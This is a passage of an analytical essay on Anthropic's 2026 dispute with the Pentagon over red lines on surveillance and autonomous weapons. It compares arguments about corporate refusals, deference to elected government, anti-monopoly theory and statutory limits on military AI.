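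Patel is also sceptical that concentration would protect the public. A government has only three leading AI companies to pressure, and it controls power permits, antitrust enforcement and contracts with the companies that supply their chips and funding. Wider competition would not solve the problem either. He expects other developers to match today's best models within 12 months, and some vendor will then agree to help with surveillance. He concludes that only laws and political norms can prevent this.

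The events of 2026 fit his expectation. OpenAI filled "the niche vacated by Anthropic", according to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *All Lawful Use*, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees against the same two uses. The Pentagon would have had alternatives even if every large company had refused, because it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, as Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* points out. Anthropic itself did not claim that its refusal should bind the Pentagon, and had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

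The advocacy group Protect Democracy comes closer to the stronger claim in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*, which calls company restrictions essential in the absence of meaningful legal and oversight mechanisms. If a government can avoid a restriction by changing suppliers, that restriction is a weak substitute for a law. The group's position therefore gives a reason to want companies' refusals to bind the government, at least until better laws exist. But this does not mean the group wants a concentrated market, and it is also pressing its case in Congress.

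A company's refusal can be useful even if it doesn't stop the government. Patel values Anthropic's refusal because it helps establish a norm against mass surveillance. TPM's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* argues that companies owe duties to the whole democratic constitutional order, including duties to resist autocratic demands and to warn. A warning can reach voters and legislators even if the government has already found another supplier. This benefit requires companies willing to speak and a legal system that protects them, but it does not require a concentrated industry.

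### Blocking good policies as well as bad ones

The hardest objection to the stronger claim is that a firm powerful enough to stop a bad policy can also stop a good one. A firm's refusal to cooperate is effective when the government lacks alternatives, whether or not the refusal is justified. A company that can prevent mass surveillance might also be able to prevent a tax authority from using AI to investigate large companies, or a regulator from using it to test AI products.

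A stronger legal right to refuse government demands would help companies avoid accountability as well as protect the public. A commentator with a background at the Federal Trade Commission, writing in Fortune (2026), supported Anthropic's lawsuit, in which the company used the First Amendment to protect the public against the government's wishes. But the commentator also noted that technology companies have for years used the First Amendment to avoid legal accountability.

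Defenders can answer that letting a bad policy through is worse than blocking a good one. Suppose that stopping a bad policy does ten times as much good as stopping a good policy does harm. Binding refusals would then be worth having if more than one in eleven of them stopped a bad policy. If the two mistakes were about equally harmful, companies would need to be right more than half the time. The argument about force matters most here, because it is the main reason to think that state abuses are so much worse.

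### Withholding and commanding

The best reply to the objection is that refusing to supply AI is a narrower power than commanding others. A company that refuses cannot arrest anyone, spend public money or start a policy of its own. If it refuses for a bad reason, the government has to do without one company's product, as it did before the product existed, and the legislature may be able to overrule the company. The damage from a foolish refusal is therefore limited, while a government that can command any company has no similar limit on what it can make companies do.

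This reply is persuasive when a company refuses to start supplying a service, but weaker when it withdraws one that the government already relies on. A tax office that has replaced its clerks with AI cannot easily return to its old methods if the supplier leaves, because the clerks have gone. Amodei's statement described Claude's military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, as "mission-critical". Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the attack on Iran less than 24 hours after President Trump's ban. A sudden withdrawal then could have done much more harm than a refusal to sign the original contract.

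A company can also attach conditions to an essential service. If losing the service would harm a government more than giving in, the government has a reason to give in. The company could demand a tax exemption or a weaker safety law as easily as a limit on surveillance. Although it would only be threatening to withhold its product, the effect would be much the same as a command.

The distinction becomes harder to draw when AI systems carry out public work. If models decide benefit claims, the supplier's choices about what its models will refuse to do become part of benefits policy. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, warn that dependence on private AI already moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, without public input. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years,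 including soldiers and police. A company that writes its models' principles would then influence the state's everyday actions without ever threatening to leave.

Contracts can preserve some of the distinction. They could require a supplier to state in advance which uses it will refuse, give long notice before withdrawing, and make no demands unrelated to how the government uses its product. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 came fairly close to this, since its two prohibitions were long-standing and it did not threaten a sudden withdrawal. But these limits make a refusal safer by giving the government time to find a substitute, and the more time it has, the less likely the refusal is to constrain it.

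## The view that suppliers must defer to elected government

Someone can accept that Anthropic was free to turn the Pentagon down and still think it had no right to set terms for how the military uses AI. On this view, a supplier may decline to sell, but it may not govern what its customer lawfully does with the product. People who hold this view often conflate three arguments, about authority, power and reliability, each of which can succeed or fail without the others. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argues that these decisions belong to elected leaders. The analyst Ben Thompson argues that no state will tolerate a private veto over something like nuclear weapons. Pentagon officials argue that commanders cannot plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation.

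### Declining a sale and holding a veto

A company's refusal to sell amounts to a veto if the customer has no other way to meet the need; otherwise, the company is only declining a sale. The wording of a contract does not show which it is doing. Selling a model for every purpose except two is much the same as declining to sell it for those two, and ordinary software licences routinely restrict lawful uses.

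Anthropic's position in early 2026 had features of both. O'Brien (2026) reported that it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which fits a company declining a sale. But in February, Fortune (2026) described Claude as the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks. Until other models were ready there, Anthropic's two conditions covered, at least on paper, all the classified work the Pentagon could do with such a model.

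Luckey would not even let companies choose their customers. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him as saying that a defence company wants a "corporatocracy" if it goes beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with. He applies this to Google, which in 2018 left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Taken literally, his principle would oblige any capable company to work for the military on request. That goes well beyond US law, which normally lets companies decide whether to bid for government work. He could make his argument about contract terms without so strong a principle.

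### Luckey's argument about authority

Luckey's example is a term banning the targeting of innocent civilians, which almost nobody would oppose. To apply it, someone has to decide whether a civilian engineer who repairs missile launchers counts as innocent, how sure a commander must be of a person's identity, and whether a strike on a barracks "targets" the family next door. Governments have answered these questions in law and military policy, though they disagree on some answers. If the term is also in a supplier's contract, the supplier's interpretation competes with the government's. Even a simple term therefore moves some policy decisions from elected officials to company staff whom voters cannot remove.

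He is right that such terms need interpreting, and "mass surveillance" is vaguer than "civilian". But a government keeps its authority when it agrees to a limit. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's red lines when it signed the 2025 contract, and officials who regret such a deal can end it or let it lapse. The authority argument therefore supports the Pentagon's freedom to reject the terms, but does not show that Anthropic was wrong to propose them.

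Luckey seems to object less to the limits than to the way Anthropic asked for them. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he says that somebody with more tact could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies". If a more tactful supplier may obtain the same restrictions, the restrictions do not in themselves usurp the government's authority. That leaves his argument that the government must have the final say over what the restrictions mean.

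It also matters which part of the government decides. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who shares Luckey's worry about corporate rule, complained that Congress was absent from the dispute. Without Congress involved, deferring to elected government meant deferring to one department's reading of existing law, so some people want legislatures to set the limits instead.

### What "lawful" settles

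The Pentagon answered that the law already sets the limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. If that were its full position, accepting the two red lines would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do.

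Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is unlawful and that autonomous weapons would probably violate international law under current conditions, because they would do so little to spare civilians. A contract for "any lawful purpose" therefore arguably excludes both uses already, so it is odd that either side fought over stating this explicitly.

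The two sides may have disagreed about who decides, as Luckey's argument suggests, or about what the law allows. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, did not deny to Pirate Wires that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons.

Secrecy makes such disagreements harder to resolve. In classified work, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and the people affected cannot challenge a programme they have never heard of. A federal appeals court ruled only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. A requirement that uses be lawful is therefore an effective limit only where a court or legislature can find out about a use in time to stop it. Deferring to the executive is not always the same as deferring to the law, though this does not give a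 supplier the right to decide, especially since it may also know little about the classified use.

Thompson's own view of law adds to this doubt. In Stratechery he calls international law "fake" because no one can enforce it against states. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's promise to keep to lawful uses constrains the Pentagon only as far as someone can enforce it.

### What voters wanted

Luckey wants decisions about military AI to stay "in the hands of the people". When pollsters asked the people, more of them sided with the companies. The poll that Wiblin cited against him comes from The Economist/YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,563 adult US citizens from 6 to 9 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Question 27 was "Which of the following comes closest to your view?", and the results were:

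| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The military "should be able to use AI tools any way it wants" | 25% |
| The companies "should be able to restrict how" the military uses their tools | 44% |
| Not sure | 32% |

Wiblin's "nearly twice as many" is accurate, but 44% is not a majority. The poll's wording probably also reduced support for the military's position, because "any way it wants" is a broader demand than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses". Opinion followed party lines, with Democrats favouring the companies' right to restrict use by 64% to 10% and Republicans favouring the military by 47% to 24% (YouGov, 2026).

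Other polls with different wording also found more support for the companies. A Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, published in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), named the two disputed uses and found that 53% would let companies restrict their technology, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) offered 1,541 registered voters a middle option. Of these voters, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees.

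An election can still authorise a use of AI that most voters oppose, because voters choose people rather than policies. Officials may lawfully do unpopular things and answer for them at the next election. But voters can punish only what they know about, so an election gives much weaker authority for a secret surveillance programme than for an open one.

The polls do not show firm opinions or much trust in the companies. In the Morning Consult survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

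### Thompson's argument about power

Thompson starts from Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He argues that some capabilities are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that controls it would be building a power base that could rival the US military. In the passage Gruber quotes, Thompson sees only two options. Either Anthropic accepts "a subservient position" and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei. Thompson concedes that models are not yet that powerful, so his argument is about where AI is heading.

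It is unclear whether Thompson is predicting what states will do or defending it. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he describes his claim as a prediction and does not endorse the Pentagon's conduct. But Stratechery's one-line summary of the essay calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate and its position "intolerable", which sounds like a judgement. Many readers took the essay as a judgement too. Gruber read it as a case against corporate rule, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism. A post on the blog Birchtree described Thompson as saying that it is good for the government to force companies to obey.

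Thompson's argument has a mixed record as a prediction. Hegseth's threats were the kind of response Thompson expected, but by late November Anthropic had neither submitted nor collapsed, and Amodei still ran it. The government also became friendlier when Anthropic announced Mythos, a more capable model, although Thompson's logic implies that greater capability should have alarmed officials. Thompson could reply that the test will come only when AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons. That is fair, but then the events of 2026 cannot confirm his prediction either.

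The nuclear comparison is also flawed because North Korea and an AI company have different kinds of power. North Korea can deter an attack because it can retaliate, whereas an AI company has leverage because the government needs its product. A commenter on the blog Noahpinion pointed out that the military could cut the power lines to Amodei's data centres. A company that vulnerable does not rival the state's force, however hard its model is to replace. Thompson's argument would be much stronger if AI gave a company physical or cyber forces of its own.

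As Wiblin replied, even an accurate prediction would not justify the state's conduct. To show that states are entitled to act as he predicts, Thompson needs a further premise, such as that elected governments are safer holders of great power than companies. He argues this elsewhere in the essay, objecting that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, but this repeats the argument from authority. His prediction is more useful as practical advice, since a company that provokes the state into seizing its models may lose all say over their use.

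### The argument about reliability

A military might object to a supplier's conditions even if it agreed with all of them, because it has to know in advance that its tools will work. A Pentagon official says in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael's example in Pirate Wires was Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, partly in space, that would have about 90 seconds to identify and shoot down a missile, which is too little time to call a supplier.

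The example supports settling exceptions beforehand, but it does not count against limits as such. Michael himself says Anthropic was amenable on missile defence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions* quotes Amodei's claim that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not been a barrier. The D.C. Circuit took seriously the risk that a model might unexpectedly decline a request in combat. Commanders cannot plan around that risk or around a vague exclusion, but they can plan around a clear exclusion they have known about for months.

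The Pentagon's behaviour after the break suggests that Anthropic's limits were tolerable in practice and that, at least for a while, losing Claude seemed more dangerous than accepting them. Axios reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude within the company's terms. Michael said there would be exceptions to the six-month phase-out if removing Claude would endanger an operation.

Large language models can also be unreliable even when their supplier sets no red lines. Luckey told the Hoover Institution (2026) in May that the AI that flies a fighter jet is "radically different" from these models, and that engineers can build software for such tasks that responds the same way every time. If he is right, a commander has technical reasons not to rely on a model like Claude for a split-second decision, whatever the contract allows. That supports Amodei's view that today's frontier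 models are not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

Luckey's other worry, he told Axios, is that planners will have to check each operation against a patchwork of five companies' limitations if every supplier sets its own rules. Extra suppliers add to this difficulty when the military has to combine their products, but they help when the products can replace one another. Suppose that each of five suppliers independently has a 90% chance of permitting a given use. If the operation needs all five products, the chance that every supplier permits it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any one product would do, the chance that at least one supplier permits it is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.

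### When there is only one supplier

All three arguments become stronger when the military cannot replace a supplier. If only one company can do the work, its red line becomes a rule for the whole country, made by people nobody elected, rather than just a rule about its own conduct. A government with ten suppliers can switch when one refuses, so it has little reason to destroy that company, and it can keep a second system ready in case the first fails. If it has only one supplier, it must accept the company's limits, go without, or take control.

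This is why some people who favour deference conclude that a sole supplier could not remain an ordinary private company. The government could nationalise it, as the United States did with the production of nuclear material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Luckey accepts something similar for the most dangerous technologies. He told the Hoover Institution that the nuclear arsenal probably needs government involvement, and that a private laboratory could not be left to build bioweapons and defences against them without supervision. If frontier AI belonged in the same category, his reasoning would apply to every company with a frontier model, not only to the one that had refused a contract.

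The milder option is to regulate the supplier as a utility. An electricity company is often privately owned, but it must serve customers on published terms and cannot cut off a police station because it disapproves of the arrests. An AI company under a similar duty would keep its owners and profits but lose its right to refuse lawful uses. An independent regulator could set some limits on the government's use of the model, whereas nationalisation would give control of the model to the officials whom a refusal might have restrained.

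Either remedy would remove the company's power to refuse when refusing would have the most effect. People who want companies to restrain the government will see this as a serious drawback, but those who hold the deference view will see it as the purpose. A government can avoid the choice by paying to keep a second supplier ready, even when the first is better and cheaper. Each company can then refuse without stopping the government, unless they all refuse the same thing.

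## The view that concentrated private power is itself the danger

People who want companies to restrain the government and people who want companies to defer to it mostly judge a powerful supplier by what it does with its power. Anti-monopolists object to the power itself, even when the company has behaved well. They argue that depending on someone's goodwill is already a loss of freedom, and that concentrated wealth tends to capture the state or merge with it.

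### Freedom as non-domination

This idea of freedom comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American revolutionaries and is unrelated to the Republican Party. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, contrasts this idea with two rival views. Thomas Hobbes thought people were unfree only when something stopped them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. For Berlin, freedom requires every option to be open, including the ones a person doesn't choose.

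Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if every door is open and the doorkeeper never moves, anyone who walks through does so with his permission. Roman republicans similarly thought that a slave whose kindly master let him do as he pleased all his life was still a slave. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes an earlier definition of Pettit's, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in the other's choices.

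A company whose models run a country's hospitals, schools and tax offices, with no adequate rival, might charge fair prices and refuse only uses that nearly everyone opposes. On Berlin's account nobody would have lost any freedom, because the company would not have interfered with anyone, but Pettit would consider everyone who depends on the service unfree to some degree, because these terms last only as long as the company wishes. Sylvain (2026), a law professor and former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, makes this point about Anthropic in *I’ve been studying Big Tech for a long time*. He warns that the company could change its mind tomorrow about surveillance or autonomous weapons, as he has watched other companies do when their financial incentives shifted.

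Pettit's practical test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An official who has to stay on good terms with a supplier's chief executive to keep a benefits system running would fail this test, even if the executive is pleasant.

Domination comes in degrees, which Pettit measures partly by how difficult or dangerous it would be for one party to interfere with another. By that measure, Anthropic had little power over the Pentagon in 2026. It could refuse, but the government punished it for doing so. The Pentagon came closer to dominating Anthropic, at least until Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon. A supplier that a government did not dare to punish would have more power over that government.

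Under this theory, the state can dominate people just as companies can. Pettit warns that any state strong enough to protect people from private domination is probably strong enough to dominate them itself, so he wants citizens to control it through elections, courts, independent media and entrenched rights. A supplier's limit on how the government uses its AI can therefore reduce domination by the state while adding domination by the company. It may protect people from secret surveillance, but they have no more say over the limit than they had over the surveillance. A republican can welcome the protection and still want to replace it with a limit that citizens help set.

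### Companies as private governments

In the companion lectures *When the Market Was "Left"* and *Private Government*, Anderson uses the same idea of freedom to argue that many companies govern people. In her definition, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of life. It is private if it treats those orders as none of the governed people's business. Her examples include absolute monarchies and the typical American workplace. In that workplace, the boss can dismiss workers for disobeying, workers have almost no say in the rules, and only about half have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

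Anderson writes about employers, and AI suppliers fit her definition less well. A supplier can set rules on use and suspend an account, but it cannot direct a customer's whole working day. Suppliers fit the definition best when a public body builds its work around one company's model. Caseworkers then have to work within the supplier's rules, which also affect the people whose cases they decide, though those people are not customers. Sylvain fears a future in which a company's terms of service are the closest thing to a constitution for digital life.

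Anderson's argument also exposes a weakness in the case for breaking up large firms. Workers can leave an employer, but most can only move to another where they have just as little say, so a choice of employers does not free them. Likewise, a choice of ten AI suppliers would not free customers if all ten wrote their rules in private. Anderson thinks legal limits on private governors can increase freedom overall, even though they reduce the governors' own freedom.

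### From Brandeis to Khan

Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who joined the US Supreme Court in 1916, gave the anti-monopoly movement its political argument. He told a federal commission in 1915 that very large corporations made "industrial absolutism" possible and could become states within the state. He also worried that people who took orders all day would not learn the habits needed for self-government.

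Brandeis was just as wary of concentrated public power. In a 1926 dissent he wrote that the framers of the Constitution separated powers "to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", not to make government efficient. His followers therefore would rather have neither giant companies nor a giant government, and they do not see such companies as a useful counterweight to such a government.

This argument lost influence from the late 1970s, as US courts came to judge monopolies mainly by their effect on consumers, especially on prices. Lina Khan attacked that standard in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), arguing that Amazon could keep prices low while gaining control over the businesses that depended on it. Tim Wu revived Brandeis's political argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). Both later served under President Biden, Khan as chair of the Federal Trade Commission and Wu as a White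 House adviser on competition.

On this view, economic power leads to political power. A dominant company earns more than it would in a competitive market, and it has a strong reason to spend some of the surplus on political influence, to keep the rules that protect its position. Narechania and Sitaraman add a danger specific to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. If most applications rely on a few models, the companies that make them can influence what people read and discuss. A regulator concerned only with prices might see nothing wrong with a free chatbot that had this effect.

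People who hold this view think a company has too much power if it can force a government to accept its refusal, whatever it is refusing to do. This is where they disagree most sharply with people who see powerful firms as a useful check.

Anderson's history gives a reason to doubt the remedy. Egalitarians from the Levellers of seventeenth-century England to Abraham Lincoln hoped that free markets would let most people work for themselves. The Industrial Revolution ended that hope because large enterprises could produce goods more cheaply than small ones. If frontier AI has similar economies of scale, breaking up its developers could raise costs without creating lasting independence. Anti-monopolists therefore also need rules that make large firms safer to depend on.

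### What the proposed remedies would do to refusals

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust lawsuits would be enough, because cases take years and courts have narrowed the law. An old doctrine can require a monopolist to share an "essential facility" that its rivals cannot feasibly copy, but the Supreme Court treated it sceptically in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Even if courts revived the doctrine, it would mainly help competitors rather than customers, such as a government department turned away by its supplier.

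They prefer rules set in advance, like those US law has long applied to railways, telephone networks and power companies. They want these rules soon, because companies get better at blocking regulation as they grow. Their article is about competition and does not examine a company's refusal to serve a government, but their proposals would affect such a refusal in quite different ways.

**Structural separation** stops a company from combining certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred railways from carrying goods they had a stake in. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, so Google could not own both Gemini and the cloud service that hosts it. A separated company could still choose its customers, so a developer and a cloud provider could each refuse a government. But neither could cut off both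 layers, and a government could more easily pair a new model with its existing cloud. Developers would also stop renting computers from their direct competitors, which might make it easier for them to take an unpopular stand.

**Non-discrimination and open-access duties** could restrict refusals the most. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider them for models as well as for chips and clouds. A company could probably keep a red line under a rule that required only equal treatment, because a red line applies to every customer. It would lose the red line under a duty to serve every customer for any lawful use, unless the legislature made an exception for it. Either rule would stop a company from refusing one administration what it had sold to the previous one.

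**Utility-style regulation** adds control over prices and the quality and continuity of service. A duty to keep the service running would stop a supplier from withdrawing suddenly, and a fixed price would stop it from demanding more money to stay. But price control also gives the state a new way to retaliate, because a regulator who sets a company's permitted profit can punish it for refusing without calling it a security risk. Price control would be safer if the regulator were independent of the departments that buy AI.

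Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. A common programming interface, for instance, would let software written for one company's model work with another's, just as number portability lets people change phone companies and keep their number. A supplier could still legally refuse, but its refusal would cause a shorter delay.

**A public option** is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman's main example is cloud computing, and they cite Japan's plan for a public supercomputer and a proposed National AI Research Resource in the United States. They warn that the American version could end up buying capacity from the dominant cloud companies. A public cloud would let a government run open-weight models without a private provider's consent. It could also help small developers stay independent of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as long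 as officials could not expel a developer for its politics.

Cooperatives would keep the ability to refuse but give it to their users, who own and control them. If hospitals and universities owned a model together, they could decide which uses to rule out. This partly answers the complaint that nobody elected the people who draw red lines, although a cooperative's members are still only a small part of the electorate.

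Defenders of concentration can find some support in the article, where Narechania and Sitaraman note that bottlenecks can be good places to stop bad actors. A law could make cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen customers. Such a law is easier to enforce when there are only a few providers.

### The claim that firms and the state will merge

Anyone who hopes companies will check the government has to assume the two will sometimes be opponents. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has promoted a more pessimistic account, from Hard Reset's interview with its co-executive director, Sarah West. In the introduction, the interviewer writes that the federal government and the biggest AI firms have made exclusive procurement and land deals that keep power among a few players. The interviewer names OpenAI, Oracle and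 Meta as companies seeking long-term ties with the Trump administration, and also notes that the administration removed Federal Trade Commission blog posts from Khan's tenure, many of which had supported open-source AI and consumer protection.

Patel worried that a government can easily pressure a few AI companies. In the fusion account, the relationship is a bargain that suits both sides. Friendly officials can help the companies get land, electricity and contracts, and each company can deliver something valuable in return. In an industry of a hundred small firms, the government would need far more deals, and no single deal would be worth much.

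There are older examples of such closeness between states and companies. As Anderson recounts, Thomas Paine complained in the eighteenth century that the British state granted trading monopolies to elites at everyone else's expense. For three decades after 1945, a few telegraph companies secretly gave US intelligence access to international messages. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, sees similar closeness behind Anthropic's recent dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon already used Claude widely, partly through products from Palantir, a data analytics company deeply involved in surveillance. She argues that the defence establishment and technology firms are less separate than a single contract dispute suggests.

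The current evidence for fusion is suggestive at best. The deals show that companies and officials cooperate, but not that concentration caused the cooperation or that any company gave up a red line in return. Anthropic, one of the same small group of firms, refused, but its main rivals agreed to supply the Pentagon within about three months, as the fusion account would predict. Firms in a more competitive industry might have done the same, since they would all have wanted the work.

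### What German industry shows

Wu has used Nazi Germany as a warning about economic concentration. In a passage quoted in a Niskanen Center critique, he grants that the Great Depression, antisemitism, fear of communism and weak political institutions also helped bring about fascism, but argues that extreme economic concentration creates "conditions ripe for dictatorship". The economist Tyler Cowen objected to one of Wu's sources for this claim, Diarmuid Jeffreys's book on the chemical company IG Farben. He thinks the book shows how the company profited from Nazi war aims and helped build the Holocaust, but not how concentration brings such a regime to power.

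Wu's other source was the law professor Daniel Crane. In *Fascism and Monopoly*, Crane drew on business histories and the archives of the US occupation office that tried to break up German cartels (agreements among firms to limit competition). He found that big business mostly did not support Hitler before he became chancellor in 1933, which counts against the popular story that monopolists put him in power. But he also found compelling evidence that the extreme concentration of the Weimar years helped Hitler seize and consolidate total power.

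In slides for a talk on this research, Crane (2020) lists several ways this happened. From 1933 the regime offered companies monopoly profits in return for their support, which he calls a "Faustian bargain". In June 1933 it made participation in cartels compulsory, and it used the cartels to control industry. Crane contrasts this control with Hitler's less secure grip on the government, the military and the church. National champions also served foreign policy, as in IG Farben's dealings with the American company Standard Oil over synthetic rubber.

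Crane observes in *Democracy and Monopoly in Governments, Markets, and Firms* that power also became more concentrated inside the companies. His examples include IG Farben, which began as a cartel, became a single corporation in 1925 and was reorganised again in 1937–38. This affects whether a company will refuse a government, because a government can more easily win over one owner or chief executive than a company whose directors and staff can object.

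The German case supports a narrower claim than Wu's, that concentration can help a dictator already in office take control of an economy. Nobody can tell from one country how much the cartels helped, since Hitler might also have subdued a more dispersed industry. The archives also warrant some caution, because they come from officials with a mission to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy".

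The fate of those officials' programme also counts against a general law that concentrated industry destroys democracy. According to Crane, in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, the programme closed in 1949 with only one major success, the break-up of IG Farben, and American generals had protected scores of other large industrial firms. West Germany remained a democracy anyway, though occupation and a new constitution surely helped.

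Crane himself doubts that the history calls for a big change in antitrust enforcement, because current law already forbids most of the conduct that concentrated Weimar industry. That is less reassuring for AI, where a company can legally become hard to replace by building the best model. Still, a few AI developers that keep overtaking one another are very different from a German cartel.

### Are dispersed firms weaker against the state?

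The main reply to anti-monopolists is that breaking up large companies would leave the state stronger, since a much smaller company might not have survived Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon.

Anti-monopolists answer that a government can command one supplier more easily than many independent ones. If there are fifty suppliers, it has to persuade or threaten all fifty, and any of them might sue or talk to a journalist.

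Which side is right depends on whether the government needs one company to comply or all of them. Having many companies helps a government that wants a surveillance system, because it needs only one willing supplier, but hinders a government that wants every chatbot in the country to stop discussing a scandal. Suppose each of ten companies independently has an 80% chance of giving in to a demand. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or nearly 100%, while the chance that all ten give in is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With a single company, both chances are 80%.

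In practice, companies do not decide independently. A threat to the whole industry could make them all give in together, and if ten developers rent from one cloud company, a government can reach all ten by pressuring that company. Having many developers therefore protects much less against government pressure unless chips and cloud computing are also spread across many companies. Small firms could try to resist by refusing jointly, if antitrust law let them.

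German history offers some support for the anti-monopolist answer. The Nazi regime forced firms into cartels within months of taking power, which suggests it found independent firms harder to direct. But the same episode also shows how fast a determined state can concentrate an industry by decree once parliament and the courts no longer constrain it. A dispersed industry may only delay such a government, which helps only if someone else can act in the meantime.

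Anti-monopolists can accept this because they do not expect companies to be the main check on government. In Pettit's account, voters, courts, the media and citizens' associations fill that role, and a company that is too rich or too necessary can weaken all of them. Losing an occasional corporate veto is a small loss if those institutions are healthy, but a larger one if they are already failing, because breaking up the companies could remove one of the few remaining obstacles to the government before anything has replaced it.

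## The view that law and public institutions should set the limits instead

Anti-monopolists count on voters, legislatures and courts to restrain the government, but Congress had almost no part in the dispute over Claude. On the day the talks collapsed, its contribution seemed to be a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep negotiating, according to Duffy in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Some writers conclude that the choice between state power and corporate power is avoidable, because a legislature could decide what the government may do with AI instead of leaving the decision to a defence secretary or a chief executive.

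Even the Pentagon has appealed to the idea that law should set the limits. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said no company could dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", Lawfare reported. But Congress has passed very little on the subject.

### Gantt's three objections

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), Harvard law student Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines and calls the government's retaliation a brazen abuse of power. But he objects to a company setting the limits at all, which he calls "reverse regulation".

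Gantt first objects that such limits are undemocratic in origin, because Anthropic's leaders were deciding for almost 350 million Americans what their military could do, and no voter can remove them. Palmer Luckey made a similar complaint, but he wanted companies to defer to the government of the day. Gantt wants Congress to decide, so he isn't arguing for deference to one department.

He also thinks private limits are too easy to revise, because a new chief executive or board could drop a red line and leave the public without recourse. His example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic weakened it in the third version, and the company's Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". So far the two red lines have lasted better. Anthropic kept them despite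 serious consequences, while the Pentagon went back on terms it had accepted.

Gantt's third objection is that private limits displace public ones. When a government accepts a supplier's limit, nobody protests, no committee holds a hearing, and the people who might have demanded a law have less reason to. They end up with weaker protection than the law they might have won.

### Regulation by contract

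The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and explains why it restrains the government so little. Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes or terminate at will, and a supplier that objects must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. Many of the AI deals reportedly use a looser form, the "other transaction" agreement, which gives the supplier only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches soldiers through another company's platform, as Claude did through Palantir's, the developer's own agreement may not govern how they use it. The developer can threaten to leave, but by then the misuse has happened.

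The limits in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon can depend on a few words. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new term under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman points out that the Pentagon interprets those laws first, and often alone. The word "intentionally" might also exempt surveillance that is a by-product of another task. For example, an analyst who asks a model to map a foreign group's contacts could receive files on hundreds of Americans without intending to watch any of them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein added on the Lawfare podcast that the Pentagon can change its own guidelines, so they give little protection to a supplier that relies on them.

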